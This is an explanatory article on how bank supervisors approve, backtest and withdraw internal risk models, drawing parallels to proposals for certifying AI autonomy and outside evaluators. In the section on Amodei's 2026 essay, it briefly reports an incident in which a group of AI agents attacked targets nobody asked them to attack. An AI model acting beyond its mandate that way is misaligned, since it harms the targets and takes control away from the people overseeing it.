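# Approving AI autonomy the way bank regulators approve internal risk models

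## Why regulators let banks use their own risk models, and the proposal to do the same for AI

A bank funds its loans and investments mostly with borrowed money, mainly deposits, and partly with its owners' money, which is called capital. When borrowers default or trades go wrong, capital absorbs the losses first, and depositors lose money only once it has run out. Governments therefore set a capital requirement, the minimum capital a bank must hold for the risks it has taken, and a public authority called the supervisor enforces it. Under the first international rules, banks calculated this minimum with a formula set by regulators. Since the late 1990s, supervisors in the major economies have also let approved banks calculate part of it with internal models, which are risk models the banks build themselves.

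This arrangement seems odd, since the regulated firm supplies the number that constrains it, but supervisors accept it on conditions. They check the model before approving it, count its failed forecasts afterwards, and require that it be checked by people who didn't build it. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would do something similar for AI, with outside bodies certifying or monitoring AI systems that act without a person approving each action. These proposals borrow only some of the bank supervisors' practices, which are easier to understand alongside the problem the banking rules addressed.

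### One formula for every bank

Capital protects depositors and, as Lopez (1999) notes in *The Basel Proposal for a New Capital Adequacy Framework*, the government agencies that insure deposits, which pay when a failed bank cannot. *G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision endorse the publication* (2004), a press release from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the trade-off in deciding how much capital to require. A bank with too little may not survive heavy losses, while one with too much may lend less than it could. The requirement should therefore depend on the bank's risk, which means someone has to measure that risk.

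The first international attempt came in 1988, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from the large economies, adopted the Basel Capital Accord. Banks had to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Loans to governments in the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, generally had a weight of 0%, loans to banks in those countries 20%, home mortgages 50%, and loans to companies and consumers 100%. A bank therefore needed $8 of capital for a $100 loan to a company, $4 for a $100 mortgage, and $1.60 for a $100 loan to a German bank.

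The Committee kept the formula simple so that many banks in many countries could apply it, and more than 100 countries are thought to have adopted it in some form. But the formula gave banks a reason to take risks it did not measure. It treated companies as a single class, so a bank had to set aside the same $8 whether it lent to a solid firm at a low interest rate or to a shaky one at a high rate. Lopez points out that the bank would generally favour the shaky firm, because the return was higher for the same capital. Banks could also sell loans to a third party while still guaranteeing part of the losses, which reduced the capital requirement without reducing the risk as much.

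In April 1993 the Committee proposed another fixed formula, this time for market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move. Banks objected, and the Basel Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) lists their complaints. They said the formula ignored the most accurate ways of measuring risk, so it didn't reward banks for adopting them. They also said it took too little account of diversification. A bank that holds shares in both an oil producer and an airline will often gain on one when it loses on the other, so adding the two risks together overstates the danger. Many banks added that their own models were far more accurate and that running two systems side by side would waste money. The Committee accepted much of this argument, though the banks stood to gain from it.

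### Value at risk, worked through

The banks' models estimated value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. An invented example shows one common way to calculate it.

Suppose a bank's trading portfolio is worth $100 million today. The bank looks up how prices moved on each of the last 500 trading days and calculates what today's portfolio would gain or lose if each day's moves happened again. Say the six largest losses are $4.8 million, $3.9 million, $3.1 million, $2.8 million, $2.5 million and $2.3 million. Five of the 500 results, or 1%, are losses of more than $2.3 million, so the one-day 99% VaR is $2.3 million. If the future resembles those 500 days, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year.

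This method is called historical simulation. The other method widely used in the 1990s calculates VaR from the volatilities and correlations of the underlying prices, and usually assumes a shape for the distribution of gains and losses. If that shape is a normal distribution (a bell curve), the 99% point is 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, a figure that the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) uses in an illustration. A portfolio whose daily result averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1 million, would then have a VaR of $2.33 million.

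The two answers nearly match, but the methods imply very different chances of a large loss. On that bell curve, a one-day loss of $4.8 million should occur about once in five thousand years, yet the example's two-year historical record contains one. Statisticians say that such data have "fat tails", as market prices often do. VaR also doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. If the worst of the 500 days had cost $48 million instead of $4.8 million, historical simulation would still have given $2.3 million.

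### How internal models got in

The Committee tested such figures before accepting them. In the second half of 1994 it gave fifteen banks an identical test portfolio of about 350 positions and asked each for its ten-day 99% VaR. The raw answers varied widely, partly because of ambiguities in how banks had entered the portfolio and differences in how they handled options. After the Committee allowed for those, slightly over half of the answers fell within a reasonably close range, but considerable spread remained. Some banks had used a few months of price history and others several years, and they added up risks across markets differently.

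The Basel Committee called the results "sufficiently reassuring" to go ahead, which looks generous. The exercise also tested whether the models agreed and gave plausible figures for a portfolio of that size. The Committee left it to later checks on each bank to test whether the models forecast losses correctly.

Its remedy for the spread was to fix some of the settings and leave the rest of the modelling to the banks. The resulting rule, the Market Risk Amendment of January 1996, took effect by the end of 1997, and the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* marks it as the first time that banks could use internal models to set their capital for market risk. Banks without an approved model used the regulators' own formula, the standardised approach. A bank with one had to compute VaR every day, at 99%, over ten trading days, from at least a year of price history. The Basel Committee's *Overview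 of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) gives the rule for turning VaR into capital:

Requirement = the larger of yesterday's VaR and 3 × the average daily VaR over the past 60 business days.

The rules allowed banks to scale a one-day figure to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten. The $2.33 million in the example then becomes about $7.4 million, and if the average over 60 days is the same, the bank must hold about $22 million against its $100 million portfolio.

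Banks objected to the multiplier of three. Some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier, and others that such a high multiplier took away the reason to use a model. The Basel Committee answered that models miss fat tails, sudden changes in how prices move together, trading within the day, exceptional events, and the shortcuts that banks take in valuing complicated instruments. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made a stronger case in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*. They observed that with no multiplier, even a perfect ten-day 99% model would let losses exceed the required capital in one ten-day period in a hundred, or about once every four years. Asking for a 99.999% figure instead would have given what they call "a false sense of precision", because losses that rare leave almost no data with which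 to verify it.

The bank's model supplies a base that changes with the bank's positions, and the regulator chooses a blunt number to cover the part of the risk that no one knows how to check. Hendricks and Hirtle expected the main gain to be capital requirements that fit each bank's actual risks more closely, with only a modest effect on total capital. In the United States the rule applied to relatively few banks, those with trading positions above $1 billion or 10% of their assets, but these accounted for the vast majority of trading.

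A second round of rules, Basel II, extended the idea to lending, a larger part of most banks' business. The central bank governors and supervisors of the G10 countries endorsed the rules in June 2004. Under the "internal ratings-based" approaches, a bank with its supervisor's approval could use its own estimates of each borrower's risk, and a formula in the rules turned those estimates into a capital requirement. Regulators did not go as far as they had with trading. Lopez had reported in 1999 that the Committee was willing to consider full models of credit losses, but that a lack of data and the difficulty of validating the models stood in the way. Credit models are harder to validate because a loan may take years to go bad, while a trading model can be checked against about 250 results a year.

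Basel II also explicitly offered banks lower capital requirements for moving to the advanced approaches, in the hope that they would invest in better risk measurement to qualify. But a bank whose model merely understates its risks also gets lower requirements. The Basel Committee had warned in 1995 against introducing "a bias in favour of less rigorous assumptions", and most of the controls on internal models exist to contain that bias.

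### Builders, users, validators and supervisors

The 1996 rules also required a risk control unit independent of the trading desks whose risks it measured, and a separate review by internal or external auditors. This division of labour creates four roles, each with a rough counterpart in AI.

| Role | In a bank | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The staff who design the risk model | The developer, the company that builds the AI system |
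| User | The traders and managers who work with its figures | The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work |
| Validator | Staff or auditors who check the model and did not build it | The evaluator, an outside body that tests or reviews the system |
| Supervisor | The public authority that approves the model | A government body, with powers still under debate |

The comparison between banks and AI is inexact in places. The people who build a bank's risk models and those who use them are colleagues who answer to one board, but AI developers and deployers often work for different companies, and the deployer may know little about how the system was built. Developers also use their own systems in-house, in which case one company is both builder and user.

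The supervisor's role is the least settled one in AI. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) asks governments to require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators, disclose the findings and answer to the government. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covers the essay that chief executive Dario Amodei published with the framework, and predicts the familiar accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own lead. Banks faced a similar suspicion in 1993, when they asked for rules that suited them, but that did not make their criticism of the formula wrong.

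### What there would be to approve

A bank supervisor approves a model. For AI the natural object of approval is autonomy, which is easiest to see as a set of permissions. Take a system that handles a company's supplier invoices. The company could let it do any of the following:

- suggest which invoices to pay, while a clerk makes the payments
- prepare each payment and send it once the clerk has approved it
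- pay known suppliers by itself up to $5,000 and pass everything else to the clerk
- hand parts of the job to other AI agents, for instance one that checks suppliers' bank details and one that negotiates late fees

The same AI model can operate at different levels of autonomy, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds its framework on this point. The paper defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from capability, or how well the system performs. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every step, while even a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which it uses to mean something that depends on the tools a system has. An agent that can only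 operate a calculator but runs all day unattended has high autonomy and low agency.

Their scale has five levels, named after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. They define the user as whoever issues the request, so the user may itself be an AI agent, and an agent that waits for approval may be waiting for another piece of software. A rule meant to keep a person in charge therefore has to say that the approver is a person, and it has to cover the whole chain when one agent delegates to another.

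An approval would therefore name a system, a level and a setting. "System" has to cover more than the AI model. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI at the security company XBOW and tests unreleased models, says in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, that testing a model from outside can show whether it is able to do something dangerous. But he says judging the whole system may require seeing its instructions, tools, permissions and safety controls, and the logs of what it tried to do. The setting matters because the invoice system's $5,000 limit means little once someone connects the same software to a hospital's drug orders. Banking approvals are similarly narrow. During the transition to the 1996 rules, for example, a bank could use its own model for exchange rates and the standardised approach for shares. For AI approvals, Feng and colleagues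 propose an autonomy certificate, which a third party would issue to the developer.

However, a bank allowed to calculate its own capital requirement must still hold capital in case its model is wrong. Approval would let an AI system act without anyone checking first, and the permission itself includes nothing to cover losses from the system's mistakes.

### Amodei's banking precedent

The most prominent comparison with banking came in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because a group of agents, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face, had attacked targets that no one had asked them to attack. The first step of his plan was for each leading developer to give outside evaluators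 lasting, employee-like access, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He wrote that this "has precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to the step immediately. By November, Amodei had reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the work had begun, and he wanted legislation to include it.

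That same September, Harker (2026) drew a narrower lesson from the same profession in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. He argued that examiners already have some of the tools to keep banks' own use of AI safe. In banking, at least, examiners already fill the supervisor's role.

Amodei's precedent is resident examination, which differs from model approval. Examiners stationed at a large bank review the whole institution year-round and can order changes, a power his evaluators would lack. Model approval covers one model for one use. The bank applies, the supervisor tests the application against written criteria, and the permission then depends on how the model performs. A bank can have resident examiners without having an approved model. The same distinction applies to AI. Evaluators inside a developer can see how it trains and tests its systems, but that does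 not determine whether the company with the invoices should let one of those systems pay them unsupervised.

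## What a supervisor checks before approving a model

In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks and decides on their applications to use internal models. EU law requires it to grant permission to any bank that meets the requirements, as the ECB (2025) notes in its guide to internal models. To refuse permission, the ECB therefore has to identify a requirement that the bank fails. General unease about the bank isn't enough, and a danger that the requirements don't cover is hard to raise at this stage.

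### The conditions of 1996

The original criteria come from the 1996 Market Risk Amendment, which required banks to calculate VaR at 99% confidence, over ten trading days, using at least a year of prices. Each requirement closed off an easy way to get a smaller number. If returns are normally distributed, a bank that used 95% confidence instead of 99% would cut its VaR by 29% without changing its holdings, and one that used a one-day horizon instead of ten would cut it by about two-thirds. The one-year minimum stopped banks from using only the last few quiet months, though a full year can also be quiet.

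Banks also had to update their data at least every three months and model interest rates in each major currency at six or more maturities, from short loans to long bonds. A model with a single interest rate for all maturities would show almost no risk in a bet on the gap between two-year and ten-year rates.

The other conditions concern the bank's staff and procedures:

- The independent risk control unit designs and runs the model and reports directly to senior management.
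- The managers who read its daily reports have the authority to make a trader cut a position.
- The bank ties its trading limits to the model's output.
- The bank regularly runs stress tests, which estimate its losses in extreme scenarios.
- Internal auditors review the whole system, ideally at least once a year.
- The bank has enough people who understand the model, including in audit and in the back office that processes trades.

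The stress tests examine how large losses could be beyond the 99% point, which VaR doesn't measure. Banks had to replay past crises, such as the 1987 stock market crash and the European currency crises of 1992 and 1993, and also invent scenarios that targeted the weak spots of their own portfolios. The invented scenarios need more judgement because a bank can't take them from a standard list of past crises. A bank with many mortgages, for example, should test a fall in house prices.

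Supervisors also wanted evidence that the model had been reasonably accurate, and they could require a trial period before the bank used it to calculate its capital requirements.

Some requirements are much easier to check than others. An examiner can confirm in an afternoon that the model uses a 99% confidence level, but needs far longer to find out whether a risk manager could overrule a profitable trader in practice. Everyone at the bank has a reason to say yes.

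### The use test

Supervisors approve a model only if the bank also uses it to run its own business, a condition they call the use test. The 1996 rules for trading models required the bank to plan and control its risks day to day with the same model. Basel II was stricter about credit models. A bank had to rely on its borrower ratings when approving loans, managing risk and allocating capital internally, and it needed at least three years' experience of using them before it could qualify.

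The use test requires a bank to use the model in running its business, mainly because of incentives. If a bank kept a separate model for the supervisor and that model understated risk, the bank would save capital and lose nothing, so nobody inside would have much reason to look for the error. Errors in the model it uses to run the business cost it money. If the bank prices its loans for a 1% default rate and 3% of borrowers default, it loses on the loans and someone has to explain why. Daily use also exposes some errors, because a trader whose limit depends on the model will complain when it overstates risk. The same trader will keep quiet when it understates risk, so the use test can't replace independent checking.

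The test also can't require a bank to use the same estimates for capital and for its own decisions. A capital model may estimate the chance of default over one year, while a bank pricing a ten-year loan needs estimates for all ten. Basel II therefore let the two sets of estimates differ if the bank documented the differences and could justify them. This leaves much to the supervisor's judgement, and a bank might still pass by circulating daily reports that nobody acts on.

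Current practice makes part of the use test easier to verify. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, supervisors may ask a bank to show that its risk model's inputs reproduce market prices when fed into its traders' pricing models. If the resulting prices are far from market prices, supervisors can rule that the bank may not model that input. According to Management Solutions' *Guide to internal models* (2025), the ECB's 2025 revision also strengthened use-test expectations for models of counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a derivatives contract defaults.

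### From application to decision

A bank does much of the work before it applies for approval. The ECB's *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025) describes a stricter check of whether an application is ready. The bank should already have installed the model and tested it outside its live systems, so that it can switch the model on once it is approved. The ECB also reviews the problems the bank's own validators found and how the bank responded, and it does not want to receive models with material defects. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB revises guide to internal models* (2025) notes that the revised guide clarifies that senior management and the board are responsible for this readiness. If a bank keeps submitting poor applications, the ECB may examine how the bank is run.

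The 2025 guide also has a new section on machine learning, which a June 2026 update kept. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* lists criteria for explainability, data standards and justifying added complexity. A bank would thus have trouble getting an opaque model approved on forecasting accuracy alone.

Once an application passes the readiness check, the ECB investigates the model and decides whether to approve it. When a banking group operates in several EU countries, the supervisors involved must by law try to reach a joint decision within six months of receiving a complete application. The whole process takes longer, because the bank must first build, test and validate the model and, for a credit model, gather years of experience with the ratings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, approved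 five investment banks between December 2004 and November 2005, six to seventeen months after it published the rule that let them apply. It approved most of them before finishing its inspections.

Many approvals come with conditions. Cade (2007), a manager at the accounting firm Deloitte, wrote that British supervisors had so far approved few credit models unconditionally. A supervisor can set deadlines for repairing particular weaknesses, or require extra capital in the meantime. Under the current Basel rules, supervisors can raise the capital multiplier for qualitative failings. Conditional approval is often more sensible than refusing a model that is mostly sound. But the bank then uses a model with known defects, and somebody has to check later that the bank has repaired them.

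### How much one approval covers

Supervisors approve a model for a particular type of risk and part of the bank's business. A bank may have permission to model the price risk of its trading portfolio but not the credit risk of its loans, or to model mortgages but not loans to companies. Under the current Basel rules for trading, supervisors approve the use of models separately for each trading desk, a group of traders with a common strategy. Each desk has to pass its own tests, and a desk that fails moves to the standardised approach while the others keep their models.

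The rules also cover individual inputs. If an input has too few market prices, or the bank sets its value by judgement, the bank generally can't treat it as modellable and must hold separate capital for it. The EU has delayed the new trading rules, so the ECB's guide has one chapter each for the old and new market-risk regimes.

Narrow approvals limit the damage a bad model can do, but they also give a bank the chance to use its model only where it produces a lower capital requirement than the regulators' formula. EU law therefore normally requires a bank to get permission before it gives up an approved credit model, and the bank must show that it isn't doing so to reduce its capital requirement.

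Until July 2027, the EU is making it easier for banks to return from their own credit models to simpler approaches. By August 2025, at least 15% of the banks with approved credit models had asked to do so, and another 25% were discussing it with supervisors. The ECB encourages this because it thinks a bank can maintain its models better if it has fewer of them. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, the number of rating systems fell by 18%, but the share of exposures covered by models fell by only 3.3%, so banks were mostly dropping models of small portfolios.

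### Changing a model, and losing permission

An approved model soon changes, because banks enter new markets, collect new data and find mistakes. Under EU law, a bank needs new permission for a material change. It only has to notify the supervisor of other changes, some beforehand and others afterwards.

Under a 2014 EU regulation, a change to a credit model is material, and needs permission, if it would reduce risk-weighted assets by at least 15% for the loans the model covers, or by at least 1.5% for the whole group's credit risk. Some changes of method need permission whatever their effect. The numerical thresholds apply only to reductions, since a bank has little motive to hide a change that raises its own requirement. The regulation also forbids splitting one material change into smaller ones, so a bank can't avoid the 15% threshold by making three changes that each cut the figure by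 6%, for a total of about 17%.

The ECB also wants banks to make fewer changes to the same model in quick succession, because each change may require another investigation. Repeated investigations would be a bigger problem for AI systems, which developers update often.

EU supervisors must review a bank's permission to use its model at least every three years. A bank that stops meeting the requirements has to present a plan and a deadline for complying again, unless it can show that the effect is immaterial. If the bank seems unlikely to meet the deadline, the supervisor revokes the permission or restricts it to the parts that still comply. For trading models, the supervisor can also revoke permission or order the bank to improve the model quickly if there are many exceptions.

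A bank that loses permission to use its model can stay in business under the standardised approach, so a supervisor can more readily threaten to withdraw permission than to close the bank. Withdrawal is still awkward because models tend to fail when markets are falling, and withdrawing permission then may raise the bank's capital requirement just as losses are reducing its capital.

### Bear Stearns and the SEC

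In 2004 the SEC created a voluntary programme that let large investment banks calculate their brokers' capital with mathematical models instead of the standard rule. In return, the parent company accepted SEC supervision of the whole group. Five firms with no other main supervisor joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. They wanted the more favourable capital treatment, and an EU directive would have restricted their European business without group-wide supervision.

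After Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, the SEC's Office of Inspector General audited the programme at a senator's request. Inspectors were supposed to verify what each firm had told the SEC and assess whether it had put its risk controls into practice. The audit report, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), found that the SEC approved four of the five firms before the inspectors had finished. It approved Bear Stearns before they had even sent their letter listing the deficiencies they had found.

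The staff who recommended the approvals said they had discussed the problems with the firms orally and were comfortable with the answers. For example, Bear didn't keep its internal auditors' working papers, and SEC staff had agreed that they must settle this with Bear before approval. They later believed Bear had corrected the problem, but they never checked. In 2007 the SEC moved responsibility for inspections from one office to another, and each office then regarded the old findings as the other's job.

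The review of Bear's models was weakest on mortgage securities, where Bear had most at stake. Bear's business was increasingly concentrated in these securities, but its risk managers' expertise was in exotic derivatives. When Bear joined the programme, its models do not seem to have included house prices, borrowers' credit scores or how often borrowers fell behind on payments. Its VaR models also missed the risk that investors would demand much higher yields on mortgage securities without a guarantee from a government-backed agency.

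In 2005, Bear had proposed stress tests to cover that gap. Albert Kyle, a finance professor whom the Inspector General hired for the audit, found no documents showing that Bear ran them before 2007. He also concluded that Bear should have completed a review of the mortgage models before the subprime crisis, and that the review was still unfinished when the firm collapsed.

Bear did badly on the use test too. Kyle thought its traders probably hedged with their own models, and Bear used its VaR figures more for regulatory reporting than for managing risk. The SEC was therefore looking at a different measure of risk from the one the traders acted on.

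It is harder to say how much the approval contributed to the collapse. By its own figures, Bear met its capital requirement throughout, including in its last week. It also had about $21 billion of liquid assets in early March, against a required $5 billion. It collapsed because lenders stopped renewing even loans backed by good collateral. The SEC had designed its liquidity requirement on the assumption that such loans would remain available, which a better mortgage model would not have corrected.

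The SEC Office of Inspector General thought that thin capital might have contributed to Bear's collapse, though it did not claim that poor oversight caused it. Lenders had already grown reluctant to lend to Bear without collateral, which suggests that they didn't trust the official capital ratio. The office also pointed to leverage, which the new programme did not limit. The old rules had let brokers choose a limit on debt of 15 times their net capital. Bear's assets reached about 33 times its equity, but that figure covers the whole group and the old limit applied to the brokers, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the programme loosened the rules.

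The approval's effect on the supervisors is clearer. Kyle found no evidence that SEC staff had pressed Bear to raise capital before March 2008. Although the staff knew of many weaknesses in Bear's risk management, they acted as though they had no mandate to press for more capital while its capital ratio stayed above 10%.

The Inspector General recommended that the SEC complete its inspections before approving any more firms. The division in charge of the programme rejected this recommendation, though it accepted 20 of the 23 addressed to it. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, instead emphasised that the firms' freedom to leave the programme had weakened it. That freedom would also have weakened any threat to withdraw an approval, since a firm under pressure could leave.

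### Northern Rock

The British mortgage bank Northern Rock had grown by around 20% a year for over a decade, and deposits had not kept up with its lending. At the end of 2006 about 70% of its funding came from financial markets, most of it from selling securities backed by its mortgages. On 29 June 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank supervisor, gave it permission to use its own credit models under Basel II.

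This could free a lot of capital for a mortgage lender. If a bank's model cut the risk weight of a £100 mortgage from the 1988 formula's 50% to, say, 15%, the capital requirement would fall from £4 to £1.20. The bank could then lend against the other £2.80 or return it to shareholders.

On 25 July 2007, Northern Rock raised its interim dividend by 30% and credited the benefits of Basel II, according to a passage of its results quoted in the blog post *Northern Rock interesting angle* (Not a sheep maybe a goat, 2007). It also planned to buy back shares. *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* (The Irish Times, 2007) adds that the bank repeated a warning about slower profit growth the same day.

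Investors lost confidence in mortgage securities over the summer, and in September Northern Rock had to ask the Bank of England for help. The news set off a run that began on Friday 14 September, eleven weeks after the approval. Depositors withdrew about £3 billion in three days, around 11% of the bank's retail deposits, according to *The Failure of Northern Rock* (Bruni and Llewellyn, 2009).

Northern Rock said the approval led to the higher dividend, but the bank had built up its dependence on market funding over ten years under the old formula. It failed because investors stopped funding it. Its credit models estimated how many borrowers would default and how much the bank would then lose, so even perfectly accurate models would not have predicted that loss of funding. The dividend probably mattered little to the run, since the bank cancelled it in late September before paying it.

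Capital may have played a larger role. Marco Onado, a contributor to Bruni and Llewellyn's collection, calls the episode a crisis of securitisation and capital, and argues that Northern Rock had exploited the loopholes in the 1988 rules as fully as it could. If he is right, thin capital helped bring the bank down, but that capital was thin mostly because of the regulators' own formula. The new models would have let the bank reduce its capital further, which it had only just begun to do.

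The more serious charge against the FSA is that it let Northern Rock reduce its capital without dealing with its funding risk. Bruni and Llewellyn's volume includes earlier warnings that heavy reliance on market funding left the bank exposed. A review of credit models would not normally cover funding risk, so the job fell to the bank's regular supervisors. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, about eighteen months before the run, an FSA panel had put the bank on the lightest form of supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three.

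The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (January 2008) puts most of the blame on Northern Rock's directors, for their reckless dependence on market funding, but also finds that the FSA "systematically failed in its regulatory duty". The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that its supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) quotes him as adding that it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

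The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), about a larger bank that failed a year later, partly explains the inattention. Before the crisis, the FSA believed that the Basel II capital rules would by themselves keep banks sound, so it gave less priority to the risk of a bank failing than to the fair treatment of customers.

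## How backtesting counts exceptions and what the count can detect

Supervisors examine a model closely when a bank applies to use it, but may not do so again for several years. In between, they rely on a running count of exceptions, which are days when the bank lost more than its model had forecast. The count comes from backtesting, the comparison of past forecasts with actual results. The Basel Committee published its rules for the count in January 1996, alongside the Market Risk Amendment. Too many exceptions raise a bank's capital requirement, and in serious cases the supervisor can stop the bank from using the model.

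The count is simple and needs few statistical assumptions, but it tests a forecast about days so rare that a year contains only a few.

### A year of forecasts

Each evening the bank uses its model to calculate the 99% VaR of its positions for the next trading day. A day later it compares that figure with its profit or loss and records an exception if the loss is larger than the VaR. Once a quarter it adds up the exceptions from the past twelve months, or about 250 trading days. A correct 99% model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions a year.

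For the hypothetical $100 million portfolio with a VaR of $2.3 million, a loss of $2.2 million is not an exception, while losses of $2.4 million and $48 million each count as one exception.

The capital requirement uses a ten-day VaR, but the backtest uses a one-day VaR. Over ten days, traders buy and sell so much that the result has little to do with the portfolio the model measured. Even within one day, traders make gains and losses on positions they opened that morning, which the forecast could not include. Banks also earn fees from customers, and these can hide an exception. If the portfolio loses $2.6 million on a day when the bank collects $500,000 in fees, the bank reports a loss of $2.1 million and no exception.

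The Basel Committee therefore urged banks to also calculate a hypothetical result, which is what the previous evening's positions would have gained or lost if nobody had traded. It saw a use for the actual result too, since a correctly calculated model can still miss much of the volatility in a bank's trading. It let national supervisors decide how much weight to give each result. In *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks validated their models against profits that included fees, commissions and trading during the day. They concluded that this can lead supervisors to accept flawed models and can significantly reduce the capital banks hold.

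### The zones and the multiplier

The number of exceptions puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone. Above four exceptions, the rules add to the basic multiplier of three that they apply to the bank's average VaR:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Addition | Multiplier | Chance that a correct model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 0 | 3.00 | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | 3.40 | 10.8% |
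| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.03% |

If the bank's ten-day VaR stays at about $7.4 million, moving from green to red raises its capital requirement by one third, from about $22 million to about $29 million.

The Committee chose additions to the basic multiplier of three that should bring a deficient model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. On a bell curve, the 99% point is about 13% further from the mean than the 98% point, so the bank's VaR needs to rise by 13%. Raising the multiplier by the same proportion adds about 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.65 for seven exceptions and 0.99 for ten, almost exactly the Committee's figures. The Committee wrote that concern about fat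 tails also influenced the additions. If so, the influence was small, and most of the protection against fat tails has to come from the basic multiplier.

The multiplier also stops rising at ten exceptions, so a bank with 30 gets the same multiplier as a bank with ten, even though its model is much worse.

### Why there is no single pass mark

The probabilities come from the binomial distribution, which also describes repeated tosses of a biased coin. If each day independently has a 1% chance of an exception, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

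P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chances of one, two, three and four are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. Together these come to 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years.

The yellow zone begins at five exceptions, the smallest number for which a correct model's chance of producing that many or fewer reaches 95% (it is 95.88%). Just over 10% of correct models, rather than 5%, end up in the yellow zone or worse, because the zone includes the fifth exception itself. The red zone begins at ten exceptions, where the cumulative chance reaches 99.99%.

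Replacing 1% in the formula with other daily probabilities gives the results for wrong models. The figures in this table follow from the error rates the Committee published.

| Days the model really covers | Average exceptions a year | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
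| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions stays in the green zone in 44% of years. Small differences in coverage can also have a considerable effect on the capital requirement. If returns are normally distributed, lowering coverage from 99% to 97% reduces both VaR and the capital requirement by about a fifth.

Any single pass mark would either reject too many correct models or accept too many incorrect ones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject about one correct model in nine and still accept 44% of the 98% models. If they rejected only models with seven or more, they would reject just 1.4% of correct models but accept 76% of the 98% models and 37.5% of the 97% models. The Committee therefore refused to set a single pass mark. It wanted supervisors to leave green models alone, act almost automatically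 on red ones, and ask for more information about those in between.

More data would make it easier to tell correct models from inaccurate ones. Over 1,000 trading days, rejecting models with 15 or more exceptions would reject about 8% of correct models and accept about 10% of models with only 98% coverage. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, and by then the bank may have changed its model and its business. The same trade-off applies to an AI system approved on condition that it fails no more than once in a hundred tasks, although it may complete a thousand tasks in a day.

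### What a bank may say in its defence

In the yellow zone the bank has the burden of proof. The supervisor presumes that the multiplier should rise, unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound. The bank has to document and explain every exception, and the 1996 rules sort the explanations into four groups:

- The bank's systems failed to capture its positions or contained an error. For example, a foreign office reported its positions incorrectly, or the software divided by 250 when it should have divided by 225.
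- The model was too coarse, perhaps because it had too few maturities for interest rates.
- The bank was unlucky, or prices moved more than the model expected or in unexpected combinations.
- Traders lost money on positions they took after the bank had calculated the forecast.

The first group is the most serious. The addition should apply, and the supervisor may have to withdraw the model. The addition also generally applies to a coarse model if the bank has this problem more than other banks do. Bad luck and unusual markets are the best defence, since the Committee didn't want to punish banks for chance. The bank can support its case with separate backtests of individual trading units, which may show that the exceptions come from one source, or with backtests at other confidence levels. At 95%, for instance, a correct model should have about twelve exceptions a year, which provides more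 data to examine.

The weakness in this defence is that a bad model also produces exceptions when markets become volatile. A bank can nearly always say truthfully that prices moved more than its model predicted. The supervisor cannot tell from the count whether a better model would have predicted the move, and has to know a lot about the bank's model to decide.

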